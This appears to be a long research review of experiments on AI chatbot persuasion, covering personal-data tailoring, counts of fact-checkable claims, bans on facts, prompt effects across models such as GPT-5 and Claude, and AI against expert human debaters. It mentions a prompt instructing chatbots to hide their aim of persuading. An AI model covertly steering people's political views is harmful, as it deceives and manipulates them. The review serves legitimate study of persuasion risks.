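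Raters who saw only the toxic comment and the reply thought the version that used both the conversation and the user's past comments was more likely to persuade the abusive user than the generic version. A separate group of raters also saw the background. They rated the version that used only the conversation as significantly more likely to persuade the user than the generic version, but not the version with the user's history. Part of the benefit may therefore come from following the discussion, which doesn't require a profile of the user.

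Cima and colleagues also found that four fine-tuned versions did worse than the generic one on relevance, adequacy, truthfulness and persuasiveness. One of the four had received the same context as the successful version with both kinds of data, which suggests that the fine-tuning, rather than the personal data, caused the worse results.

Replies that used the conversation and the user's history were also about a third longer on average than generic ones, which might have made them seem more persuasive. The raters were guessing how someone else would react, and a reply that looks convincing to a bystander may annoy the person it addresses. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which AI replies written for a specific hateful post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

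In the remaining study, *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 813 people in China talked about genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3. Depending on the group, the chatbot had information about the person's demographics, their view of the risks, both, or neither. Attitudes and willingness to eat such food improved in all four groups. Only the chatbot with both kinds of information was more persuasive than the generic one, and mainly among people whose view of the risks was already positive.

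This is evidence that tailoring can help, but it added little for people who think the food is dangerous, who are the people a campaign most needs to persuade. Xi and colleagues also tested three kinds of tailoring on two outcomes, which made a positive result by chance more likely. Their participants were unusually young and educated, and 94% had some college education.

### What a null result shows

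Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz criticized Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment in a letter to the journal. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) restates their two main objections, that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough and that the experiment had used "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics". On this view, the lack of a gain from tailoring was to be expected and could not show that AI tailoring fails.

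Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first objection, and their own data contain evidence for it. After reading the message, participants said what kind of person would find it persuasive. Those who read a correctly tailored message were only about 4 percentage points more likely than those who read a generic one to say it would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. Most people thought all the messages would appeal fairly widely. The overlapping arguments in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues are further evidence for the objection.

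But weak personalization is also a finding about the technology. The researchers asked GPT-4 to use the attributes to choose its arguments, tone and style, and it produced these messages. A persuader with the same data and prompt would have got the same messages. The objection is a problem only if its supporters raise it after every null result and never after a positive one. Researchers could avoid that by deciding in advance how different a tailored message must be from a generic one for the test to count.

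The two sides disagreed about psychological data. Hackenburg and Margetts called the objection puzzling because decades of political research link party, race, age and gender to how people think and vote. They added that campaigns have information on these traits, whereas personality scores are much harder to get. Their study, unlike several that Teeny and Matz cited, directly measured opinion change in a large randomized experiment.

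These replies address different questions. Demographic and political data are the right test of what an ordinary campaign could gain today, but a null result from ten survey answers is weak evidence about what a company with years of someone's private chats could do. Hackenburg and Margetts had described their result as a probable lower bound on what models could achieve, and concluded only that microtargeting was not guaranteed to help and might need richer data and more complex methods.

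Later experiments have compared chatbots given some deeper personal data with a generic chatbot. In the UK experiment, using a person's own opinion and reasons added less than 1 pp. In China, using people's view of the risks did not help by itself. In the study of beliefs about election fraud, using a summary of participants' values brought no detectable benefit. None of these is a personality profile, and the studies that did use personality did not compare it with a strong generic message. Teeny and Matz's prediction about psychological data has therefore not been refuted, mainly because no study has tested it properly.

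### Why the results differ

The table lists the gain over a generic message where the researchers measured one.

| Study | Data used for tailoring | Comparison | Length | Sample | Outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 1 to 9 demographic and political facts | Generic GPT-4 message | About 200 words | 8,587 Americans | Opinion | −1.37 pp, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | About a dozen background facts | Generic GPT-4 message | One message | 3,681 Americans in two experiments | Opinion | None detected |
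| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, in some studies with nine other facts | Same models without the data | Conversation, 7 turns on average | 76,977 British participants, some counted more than once | Opinion | 0.43 pp |
| Salvi and colleagues | 6 demographic and political facts | GPT-4 without the data | 1 or 2 sentences at each of 3 stages | 900 Americans | Opinion | Odds 1.49 times as high |
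| Simchon and colleagues | Openness to experience | Less well matched advertisements | Short advertisement | About 800 British adults per AI study | Rated persuasiveness | No generic comparison |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic posts | 280 characters | 658 Americans | Share of a 10-cent bonus | None detected |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Same | Generic posts | 280 characters | 642 Americans | Share of a 10-cent bonus | 2.6 points |
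| Cima and colleagues | Conversation, past comments or both | Reply to the toxic comment alone | Short reply | 4,797 raters | Bystanders' ratings | Higher on some measures, lower for fine-tuned versions |
| Xi and colleagues | Demographics, view of risks or both | Chatbot without the data | Conversation | 813 people in China | Attitude and willingness to eat | Only with both kinds of data |

The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Simchon and colleagues measured the benefit of a better match between message and reader, while Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether tailored messages were more persuasive than a generic one.

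The amount of personal data used explains little of the difference in results. Salvi and colleagues found a clear gain from tailoring with six facts about each person, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts found none with up to nine, and using people's own written reasons added very little in the UK. The choice of model doesn't explain the contrast between the debate and the static political messages either, since Argyle and colleagues, Hackenburg and Margetts, and Salvi and colleagues all used GPT-4.

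Length is a more promising explanation. The clearest gains came from a debate in which GPT-4 could write only a few sentences and from posts of 280 characters. Gains were mostly small or absent when the model had 200 words or a full conversation. This would make sense if tailoring mainly helps a persuader decide what to leave out. But the same short charity posts brought no gain in the first donation experiment, and combined data did help in a full conversation about genetically modified food. None of these experiments varied both length and personal data, so this remains a hypothesis.

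Chance probably accounts for some of the rest. If tailoring brings a small gain, most small experiments will miss it, and those that detect it will tend to overestimate it, because only a large estimate can reach significance in a small sample. This would produce a mixture of null findings and a few fairly large gains with wide intervals, much like the one in the table. The UK estimate is less exposed to this problem because the experiment was large, so 0.43 pp is the best available figure for conversations about policy.

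These results support the premise that personal data add little to a *strong* generic argument, at least on policy questions and with the kinds of data that researchers have tried. Data may matter much more when the generic argument is only a few sentences long. The newest models in these experiments date from the first months of 2025, and later models may be better at using a profile to choose an argument that will persuade someone.

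## Information density: the number of claims in a conversation

Personal data explain little of why some AI conversations persuade more than others, so the explanation probably lies in the arguments themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the amount of factual material matters most. They measured it as information density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that an AI makes in a conversation. A claim is fact-checkable if it is specific enough for someone to find out whether it is true, such as "Alabama's minimum wage is $7.25 an hour" but not "hard work deserves a fair reward."

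Information density is the total number of claims in a conversation, not the number per word. A chatbot that makes ten claims in 300 words has the same density as one that makes ten claims in 1,500 words. A long conversation can therefore score higher than a short one with more claims per word.

### Counting the claims

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages written by the persuading models, an average of about five claims per conversation and less than one per message.

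To check these counts, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers, who counted the claims in 198 of the messages. The researchers averaged the fact-checkers' counts and calculated the correlation with GPT-4o's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the counts rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 0.90, so GPT-4o's counts were a good guide to which messages contained more claims.

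The correlation between GPT-4o's counts and the fact-checkers' counts does not prove that GPT-4o's totals were right, because a counter who always found twice as many claims as the fact-checkers would also correlate perfectly with them. All 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o. The researchers also chose messages that ranged evenly from 0 to 10 claims, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve. But the researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the counts with participants' own ratings of how much they had learned, so the result does not depend entirely on GPT-4o's counting.

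### More claims went with more persuasion

Of the eight prompts in the UK experiment, the information prompt was the most persuasive. It beat the basic prompt, which just told the model to be as persuasive as possible, by about 2.3 percentage points. The next-best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, two techniques from research on how people change each other's minds, did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

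The information prompt also produced the most claims. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

Hackenburg and colleagues calculated this figure from the averages for each prompt, not from individual conversations. A curious participant may ask for evidence, get more claims in reply and also be readier to change their mind, so comparing individual conversations could make claims look more persuasive than they are. Random assignment gave each prompt a similar share of curious participants, so comparing averages avoids this problem.

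The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions the number of claims could account for. A condition is one combination of study, model, training, prompt and personal data. They compared three forecasts of participants' final opinions. The first used only participants' initial opinions and which study they were in. The second added the predicted average number of claims in each condition, and the third instead added a direct prediction of how persuasive each condition would be. Adding the claim count improved the forecast 44% as much as adding the direct prediction did. Among models that companies had already trained for chat, the figure was 75%.

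These percentages describe differences between conditions, not the whole persuasive effect. An average condition had 5.6 claims and moved opinion by 9.4 pp. At 0.30 pp each, 5.6 claims predict only about 1.7 pp:

5.6 × 0.30 ≈ 1.7

If the linear relationship held down to zero, a chatbot that made no claims would still move opinion by 7.7 percentage points. It may not hold there, because the first few claims could matter much more than the twentieth. Even so, the UK data do not support the stronger statement that most persuasion comes from the number of claims.

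The same arithmetic puts the 0.43 pp gain from personal data into perspective:

0.43 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 1.4

Giving the model a person's data increased persuasion by about as much as one and a half extra claims would predict. The most persuasive combinations averaged 22.5 claims, almost 17 more than the average condition. That difference predicts a gain of about 5 pp, and these combinations beat the average by 6.5 pp. The comparison with personal data only shows the relative size of two patterns, so replacing a personal profile with two more statistics might not give the same result.

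### Post-training and the reward model

Post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text and shapes how it answers, also made some models more persuasive than others. The clearest example is two versions of GPT-4o that researchers believe are the same size. The August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.62 percentage points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two directly, the gap was 3.50 points. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.59 points.

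OpenAI does not publish what it changed between the two versions, so comparing them can't show why the newer one was more persuasive. The researchers' own training is easier to interpret. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict opinion change, not to favour facts, and used it to choose among the chatbot's draft replies.

The reward model added 2.32 pp to the 7.3 pp effect of open models that the researchers had trained for ordinary conversation, and it added 1.15 claims per conversation. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations added 0.26 pp, which was not significant. With the reward model, a small version of Llama 3.1 that can run on a laptop went from about 6 pp to 9 pp and became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, so a persuader with little money could get much of the benefit.

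Chat models from the large companies gained less from the reward model. In the last of the three studies, it increased persuasion by 0.80 pp and the number of claims by 0.32 per conversation, though the increase in claims was just short of statistical significance. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

Larger gains in persuasion thus came with larger increases in the number of claims, which fits the idea that information persuades. But the extra claims are too few to explain the gains. At 0.30 pp per claim, 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 pp, less than a sixth of the 2.32 pp that the reward model added. The reward model probably also picked drafts with better-chosen claims, clearer explanations or a more effective tone. The researchers did not test which of these mattered.

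### Why this is an association

The UK experiment randomly assigned prompts rather than the number of claims, and a prompt changes many things at once. The information prompt included instructions to present new facts and studies, explain things with analogies, correct common misconceptions and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. Any of these instructions could have made the conversation more persuasive, and novelty or clear explanation might matter more than the number of claims.

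The weaker prompts raise a similar problem. A model that starts with questions, as in deep canvassing, makes few factual claims at first, but it also makes few arguments of any kind. That prompt's poor result could mean that facts persuade, or only that persuasion requires making arguments.

Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that randomly assigning a prompt shows the effect of being assigned that prompt. It does not by itself show the effect of a feature of the conversation that follows, because the chatbot and the participant create that conversation together. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll each talk to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll escalates it, so the same assignment produces two very different conversations. This limits what persuasion experiments can show about any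 one feature, though Fresh and Shin do not call it a flaw in those experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues averaged over each prompt. This accounts for the difference between therapists and trolls, but it can't separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of everything else in the prompt.

The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across the prompts is also uncertain. It was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to almost perfect. (An earlier draft gave 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.) Eight prompts are too few for a precise estimate, even when several studies test them.

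Hackenburg and colleagues give another reason to take the causal explanation seriously. In earlier experiments without AI, new information moved political attitudes in the direction it supported, largely regardless of people's initial beliefs. More informative messages were also more persuasive. Information from a chatbot probably has a similar effect, but these experiments don't confirm the estimate of 0.30 percentage points per claim.

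### Forbidding the model to use facts

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether facts matter, in experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In each country, the computer assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The chatbot knew which candidate the person preferred and which issue they cared about most. Some participants talked to a chatbot instructed not to use specific facts about the candidate's qualifications or policies.

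People rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In these two experiments, Lin and colleagues measured the gap between people who had talked to opposing chatbots, with no neutral control group. Each chatbot may therefore have moved opinion by only about half of the figures below.

In Canada, with 1,530 participants, the gap was 10.05 points when the chatbots could use facts. Banning facts reduced it by 5.88 points (interval 2.46 to 9.31), to about 4.2. In Poland, with 2,118 participants across four versions, the gap was 9.94 points, and the ban reduced it by 7.74 (interval 3.71 to 11.77), to about 2.2. The ban therefore removed 59% of the chatbots' effect in Canada and 78% in Poland.

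The Polish experiment also had a version without personalization. Removing personalization reduced the gap by only 1.58 points, which was not statistically significant. The interval runs from a loss of 6.05 points to a gain of 2.88, so personalization may have mattered more than the estimate suggests. But the estimated loss from the ban on facts was almost five times as large.

The results for voting intentions were less consistent. In Canada, people who had talked to the chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, were 9.8 pp more likely to say they would vote for him than people who had talked to the one supporting his rival, Mark Carney. The ban cut this to 2.9 pp. The reduction in the effect on intentions to vote for Carney was smaller and not significant. In Poland, the ban had no detectable effect on people's choice in the first round of the election.

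Lin and colleagues concluded that the models persuade with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. The ban on facts supports the claim about facts and evidence better than the UK claim counts do, because researchers deliberately changed the use of facts. But the no-facts prompt also dropped the standard Canadian prompt's instructions to use compelling arguments, highlight the candidate's achievements, address concerns and counter objections, while keeping those on analogies and metaphors.

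In both countries, chatbots under the ban used thought-provoking questions less and answered fewer objections in advance, according to the language models that rated the conversations. Some of the lost persuasion could therefore come from weaker reasoning. The ban also seems to have reduced factual statements without eliminating them. The Canadian fact-checking data include 1,497 statements by chatbots under the ban and 2,978 by the others, from groups of almost equal size.

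If the relationship is linear, the UK estimate of 0.30 pp per claim implies that removing every claim from an average UK conversation would reduce its persuasive effect by about 18%, whereas the ban eliminated most of the effect. Perhaps the first few facts produce most of the effect, or perhaps the ban removed much more than facts. Information about a candidate may also matter more than information about a policy.

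Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and they had volunteered, which Science Media Centre Spain listed as a source of bias. Both facts make it harder to say how large the effect would be in a real campaign, but they do not explain the difference between the two versions, since they applied equally to each.

### Newer models and the same information prompt

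*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that more information doesn't always mean more persuasion. It tested the information prompt from the UK experiment on newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants, in August and November 2025. The chatbots argued about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents.

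The comparison prompt, which Chen and colleagues call the plain prompt, instructed the model to persuade but did not suggest how. A control group watched an unrelated video. In the first experiment, the chatbots argued for the same side whatever the participant thought, and in the second they argued against the participant's opinion.

People answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For their main results, Chen and colleagues reduced this to whether a person took the chatbot's side. An effect of 0.20 means that the share of people on the chatbot's side was 20 percentage points higher than in the control group. The UK figures are instead changes in average opinion.

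The information prompt had no overall advantage on this measure. In the first experiment, it raised the share by 19.6 pp on immigration, compared with 21.0 pp for the plain prompt, and by 13.9 pp on the minimum wage, compared with 13.3 pp. In the second, it raised the share by 15.8 pp on immigration, compared with 18.4 pp for the plain prompt, and by 14.0 pp on the minimum wage, compared with 13.7 pp.

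These averages combine models with very different effects. The table gives effects for both issues combined, on the main measure and on the original five-point scale.

| Model | Share on AI's side: plain prompt | Share on AI's side: information prompt | Five-point scale: plain prompt | Five-point scale: information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 pp | 19.2 pp | 0.56 | 0.65 |
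| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 pp | 18.2 pp | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 pp | 12.7 pp | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 pp | 15.6 pp | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The information prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive in both experiments but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 0.204 to 0.110. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive, and GPT-5 did worse with the information prompt on both issues, whether it argued for or against the policy. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 had the largest effect of any combination in the table.

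The information prompt's results look better on the five-point scale, because it also registers smaller shifts, such as from "strongly disagree" to "disagree". On that scale, every model except the two GPTs did better with the information prompt, including Gemini 3. The prompt was also slightly ahead on both issues in both experiments. Its average lead was about 0.04 points, equivalent to 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 2.3 in the UK. The finding of no overall gain depends partly on how Chen and colleagues measured opinion. The reversal for GPT models appears on both measures.

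### Why the prompt may have failed with GPT-5

GPT-5 did follow the information prompt. Another model rated each conversation in the second experiment from 1 to 5 for its use of explicit sources, evidence and numbers. GPT-5's average rose from 1.76 with the plain prompt to 4.83 with the information prompt. GPT-5 persuaded far fewer people with the information prompt, despite offering far more apparent evidence.

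With the information prompt, GPT-5 also asked fewer questions about the person's situation, built less rapport and appealed less to moral values. It hedged more, often discussing uncertainty and trade-offs. In one conversation that scored 5 for both evidence and hedging, the chatbot cited cost-of-living data and then kept offering to calculate further comparisons. It asked for the participant's location, household, wage and working hours before it would continue.

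Length may have contributed too. The plain prompt included an instruction to keep replies concise, but the information prompt did not. GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, compared with 562 to 769 for the other models, and the people who talked with it wrote the least. The survey moved people on after 500 seconds, so long replies would have left less time for discussion. Chen and colleagues do not report word counts for each prompt, so this explanation is a guess.

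The information prompt also told the model to hide its aim of persuading, which should have favoured that prompt. The plain prompt had no such instruction, and in one published example the chatbot introduced itself as an AI designed to persuade. As in the UK, the experiment compared two sets of instructions and did not isolate the effect of the amount of information.

Chen and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for why their results differ from the earlier ones. First, they tested different models, and the effect of the prompt depends heavily on the model. That is probably right, but it doesn't explain why GPT models changed. In the UK experiment, the March 2025 GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were most persuasive with the information prompt. Second, Lin and colleagues forbade the model to use facts instead of asking for more. This may make a model worse at conversation generally, which would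 make facts seem more important than they are.

### Sources, numbers and calls to action

Chen and colleagues also looked for features of individual conversations that were associated with opinion change. Earlier studies had started from a fixed list of strategies, but these researchers used GPT-5 mini to compare batches of conversations from more and less persuasive conditions and generate possible reasons for the difference. They merged these into ten strategies and used GPT-5.2 to rate 4,790 conversations on each. To check the ratings, a research assistant rated 100 of the conversations. The two sets of ratings agreed closely for calls to action and for sources and numbers (correlations of 0.91 and 0.88), but hardly at all for hedging (0.11).

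Use of explicit sources and numbers did not predict opinion change. Each extra point on that rating was associated with 0.007 more movement on the five-point opinion scale, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.026. Calls to action, such as urging someone to sign a petition or contact a representative, had by far the strongest positive association, at 0.379 per rating point, compared with 0.121 for rapport. Arguing directly against the participant was associated with less opinion change, at −0.334 per point.

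GPT-5 made fewer calls to action with the information prompt than with the plain prompt, with average ratings of 1.20 and 1.81. Multiplying the difference by 0.379 gives 0.23 points, almost exactly the amount by which its effect fell on the five-point scale. The match may be a coincidence, because Claude, Gemini and Grok also made fewer calls to action with the information prompt but became more persuasive on that scale.

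Causation may also run in the other direction, with people's receptiveness shaping the chatbot's strategy. It makes sense for a chatbot to suggest signing a petition once someone agrees with it. In one of Chen and colleagues' example conversations, the chatbot says it is glad that the two are "on the same page" before urging the participant to contact their representatives. A chatbot will also argue more with someone who resists it. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and caution against reading the associations as causes.

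This problem also weakens the null result for evidence. A sceptical participant may demand sources, receive many and remain sceptical. Such conversations could hide a real benefit of evidence for other people. When Chen and colleagues compared only conversations with the same model and prompt, the estimate was still close to zero (0.019). But that comparison doesn't remove differences between participants.

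The evidence rating also differs from a count of claims, because a top score requires named institutions or studies and precise figures. In another example conversation, the chatbot said that most states with such a tuition policy require applicants to have lived there for one to three years, often with attendance at a local high school. That reply contains several fact-checkable claims but names no source, so a model can make many claims and still get a low rating for evidence. Chen and colleagues did not count claims, so their results cast doubt on the information prompt and on visible sourcing more than on information density itself.

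Later work has not resolved the conflict. In the 2026 experiments with elite debaters, every model received the information prompt, so the results can't show whether those models would have done better without it.

The evidence that facts make chatbots more persuasive is therefore stronger than the evidence that the number of claims does. Chatbots that had to avoid specific facts were much less persuasive in two countries, though the ban may also have removed some of their reasoning. Asking for more facts made most of the tested models more persuasive, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 much less persuasive. To isolate the effect of quantity, researchers would need to keep one model's strategy and tone constant while randomly assigning how many claims it may make. Limiting an AI to human speed and length comes closer to that test because it restricts how much the model can say.

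## What happened when the AI was held to human speed and length

A chatbot can produce several paragraphs full of figures in about a second, which no human can do. In experiments comparing AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited some of their chatbots to human speed and length. The models and their task stayed the same, so the drop in persuasion shows how much speed and length had contributed.

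Across four experiments, 295 human persuaders and several leading models held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the three experiments that measured opinion, participants rated one of ten UK policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, then chatted by text with a person or an AI and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to.

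### The human opponents

The weakest opponents were ordinary people from Prolific. To find better ones, the researchers ran a three-week, four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top 10% to face the AI. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively.

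Most of these people had a financial incentive to try hard. The four best in every group except the ordinary people won between £250 and £1,000. For each conversation, tournament winners and debaters also earned £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive would get £7.50.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion | AI's lead (95% interval) |
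|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
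| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI won on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Its lead was larger among people who started out less favourable to the position, and somewhat larger among those who knew less about the issue. The best individual in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect 4.0 pp below the AI's average.

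During the coaching, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and look through their own old conversations, marked with how far each had moved the other person. At any point in those conversations, they could see what the AI would have written instead. After two four-hour sessions, their messages were 19% longer and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped at all.

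Typing speed is one likely obstacle. Before the coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. The chat software also stopped people from pasting text or typing while they waited for an answer. The ban on pasting kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but it also stopped debaters from reusing a well-researched paragraph, the way a campaigner with a file of prepared answers would.

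### How the limit worked

In the second experiment, the computer assigned some participants to an AI at its usual speed and length, some to a coached debater, and some to a limited AI. Before each reply, the limited AI waited a random time around a target of 92 seconds, so that its pauses varied as a person's would.

Length was harder to control, because models told to write about 51 words often wrote more or fewer. The researchers therefore adjusted the instruction every day to bring the overall average toward the debaters':

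new target = (*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *p* is the share of planned conversations already finished, and *M* is the model's average so far. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. If the model met that target, its final average would be 51, matching the debaters'. In practice, the limited AI averaged about 55 words.

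Limiting the AI to human speed and length reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points (interval 2.8 to 5.5) and removed its lead. The difference between the limited AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, described this experiment as piling boosts on the humans and handicaps on the AI until they tied. That is a fair criticism of treating the tie as a contest result, since nobody who wanted to persuade voters would slow a chatbot down to typing speed. But the handicap helps show why the AI wins, because the comparison between the limited and unlimited AI is randomized and doesn't depend on how good the debaters were.

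When the AI was limited to replies of two or three sentences that took a minute and a half to arrive, its effect fell from nearly 14 percentage points to a little under 10, about 70% of its original size. Speed and length can therefore account for the AI's whole lead over the best humans, but for less than a third of its total effect.

### Whether the missing claims were the cause

The limited AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unlimited one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argued that the limited AI was less persuasive because it gave less information, and they tested this explanation in two ways.

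If the limit mainly removed information, participants' ratings of the AI's information should have fallen more than their ratings of its warmth, and they did. Ratings for strength of argument and for how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by 6.8 and 6.4. This supports the information account, but not strongly, because the fall in feeling understood is not trivial and people gave the ratings after the conversation. Someone who has just changed their mind may call the arguments strong for that reason.

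The other test compared 13 conditions, including groups of human persuaders and AI models with and without the limit. The average number of claims in each condition, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in the average effect on opinion (R² = 0.89). The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which counts against the idea that messages persuade simply by being long.

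Averaging over hundreds of conversations raises the R² by removing most of the differences between individuals, so claims do not explain 89% of why one person changes their mind and another doesn't. The researchers also did not randomly assign claim counts across these conditions, and a champion debater differs from an ordinary Prolific worker in many ways besides the number of facts they can type.

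### Diminishing returns

The randomized limit also gives a rough estimate of what claims are worth at high volume. Going from 12 claims to 37 multiplies the number by about 3.1, which is 1.6 doublings. If the loss of 4.2 pp came entirely from the missing claims, each doubling is worth:

4.2 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.6 pp

The earlier UK experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues found 0.30 percentage points of extra persuasion per claim. If every claim added that much, making 25 fewer claims would have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 percentage points, far more than the actual drop.

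The two results are consistent if each new claim adds less than the one before. At 2.6 pp per doubling, the thirteenth claim in a conversation adds about 0.30 pp and the thirty-eighth about 0.10 pp. The earlier experiment covered a lower range, from 5.6 claims in an average condition to about 22 in the most persuasive ones, or about two doublings. At the same rate, the difference would be about 5.2 pp over 16 or 17 claims. That is a little over 0.3 pp per claim, which matches the earlier estimate almost exactly.

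A match this close is partly luck. The two projects used different models, issues and methods of counting claims, and the interval around the 4.2 pp loss is consistent with 1.7 to 3.4 pp per doubling. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) gives some independent support for a flattening curve. It varied the maximum length of AI-written arguments and found that longer ones persuaded more, with signs of diminishing returns, but its audience was other AI models.

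The coached debaters do not fit the rule. They made about 4.6 claims per conversation against the limited AI's 12, which put them 1.4 doublings behind. They should have lost by about 3.6 pp under the rule, but they tied, and the interval rules out an AI lead of more than 1.6 pp. Something besides the number of claims must have helped the debaters or hurt the limited AI. The debaters may have chosen better arguments or listened better. The limited AI's long pauses may have made it less persuasive.

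The researchers' own analysis supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. They estimated how persuasive humans and AI would be if they made the same number of claims. The two were about equal when the data excluded the limited AI, but humans were ahead by 1.4 pp (interval −0.1 to 3.0) when it was included.

### What else the limit changed

The limit changed length, delay and the number of claims together. A 92-second pause gives people time to lose interest, think of objections or look something up. Two more conditions, one with long replies sent slowly and one with short replies sent immediately, would have separated these effects. If the long, slow replies kept their full effect, the loss would come from the shorter messages rather than the delay.

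The limit also made the AI seem more human, raising that rating by 7.5 points, and people may treat human opponents differently. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) described studies in which people discussed everyday questions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many saw no point in arguing with a machine whose position was fixed. A slow, terse chatbot that passes for a person might therefore meet more resistance, even if its arguments are just as good.

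Other evidence on this point is mixed. In the GPT-4 debates by Salvi and colleagues, participants who believed their opponent was an AI agreed with it more, but FBK Magazine reported that the researchers could not tell whether the belief caused the agreement or the reverse. Conversations designed to debunk conspiracy theories worked whether or not people recognized their partner as an AI, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. The limit changed perceived humanness only modestly, so perceived humanness probably explains at most a small part of the 4.2 pp.

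The prompt may have mattered too. Every AI in the opinion experiments used the information prompt, which suits a 294-word reply better than a 55-word one. An AI limited to short replies might do better with a prompt written for them, and would then lose less than 4.2 pp.

### Why a larger number of claims might persuade

Even if the missing claims caused the whole loss, that would not explain why 37 claims persuade more than 12. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offered three explanations but could not distinguish among them.

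The simplest explanation is that each claim has some effect. Someone unsure about raising the pension age hears that people live longer, then that fewer workers support each pensioner, then that other countries have already raised theirs, and moves a little each time. Later claims add less because a good persuader makes the best points first, and because later points overlap with earlier ones.

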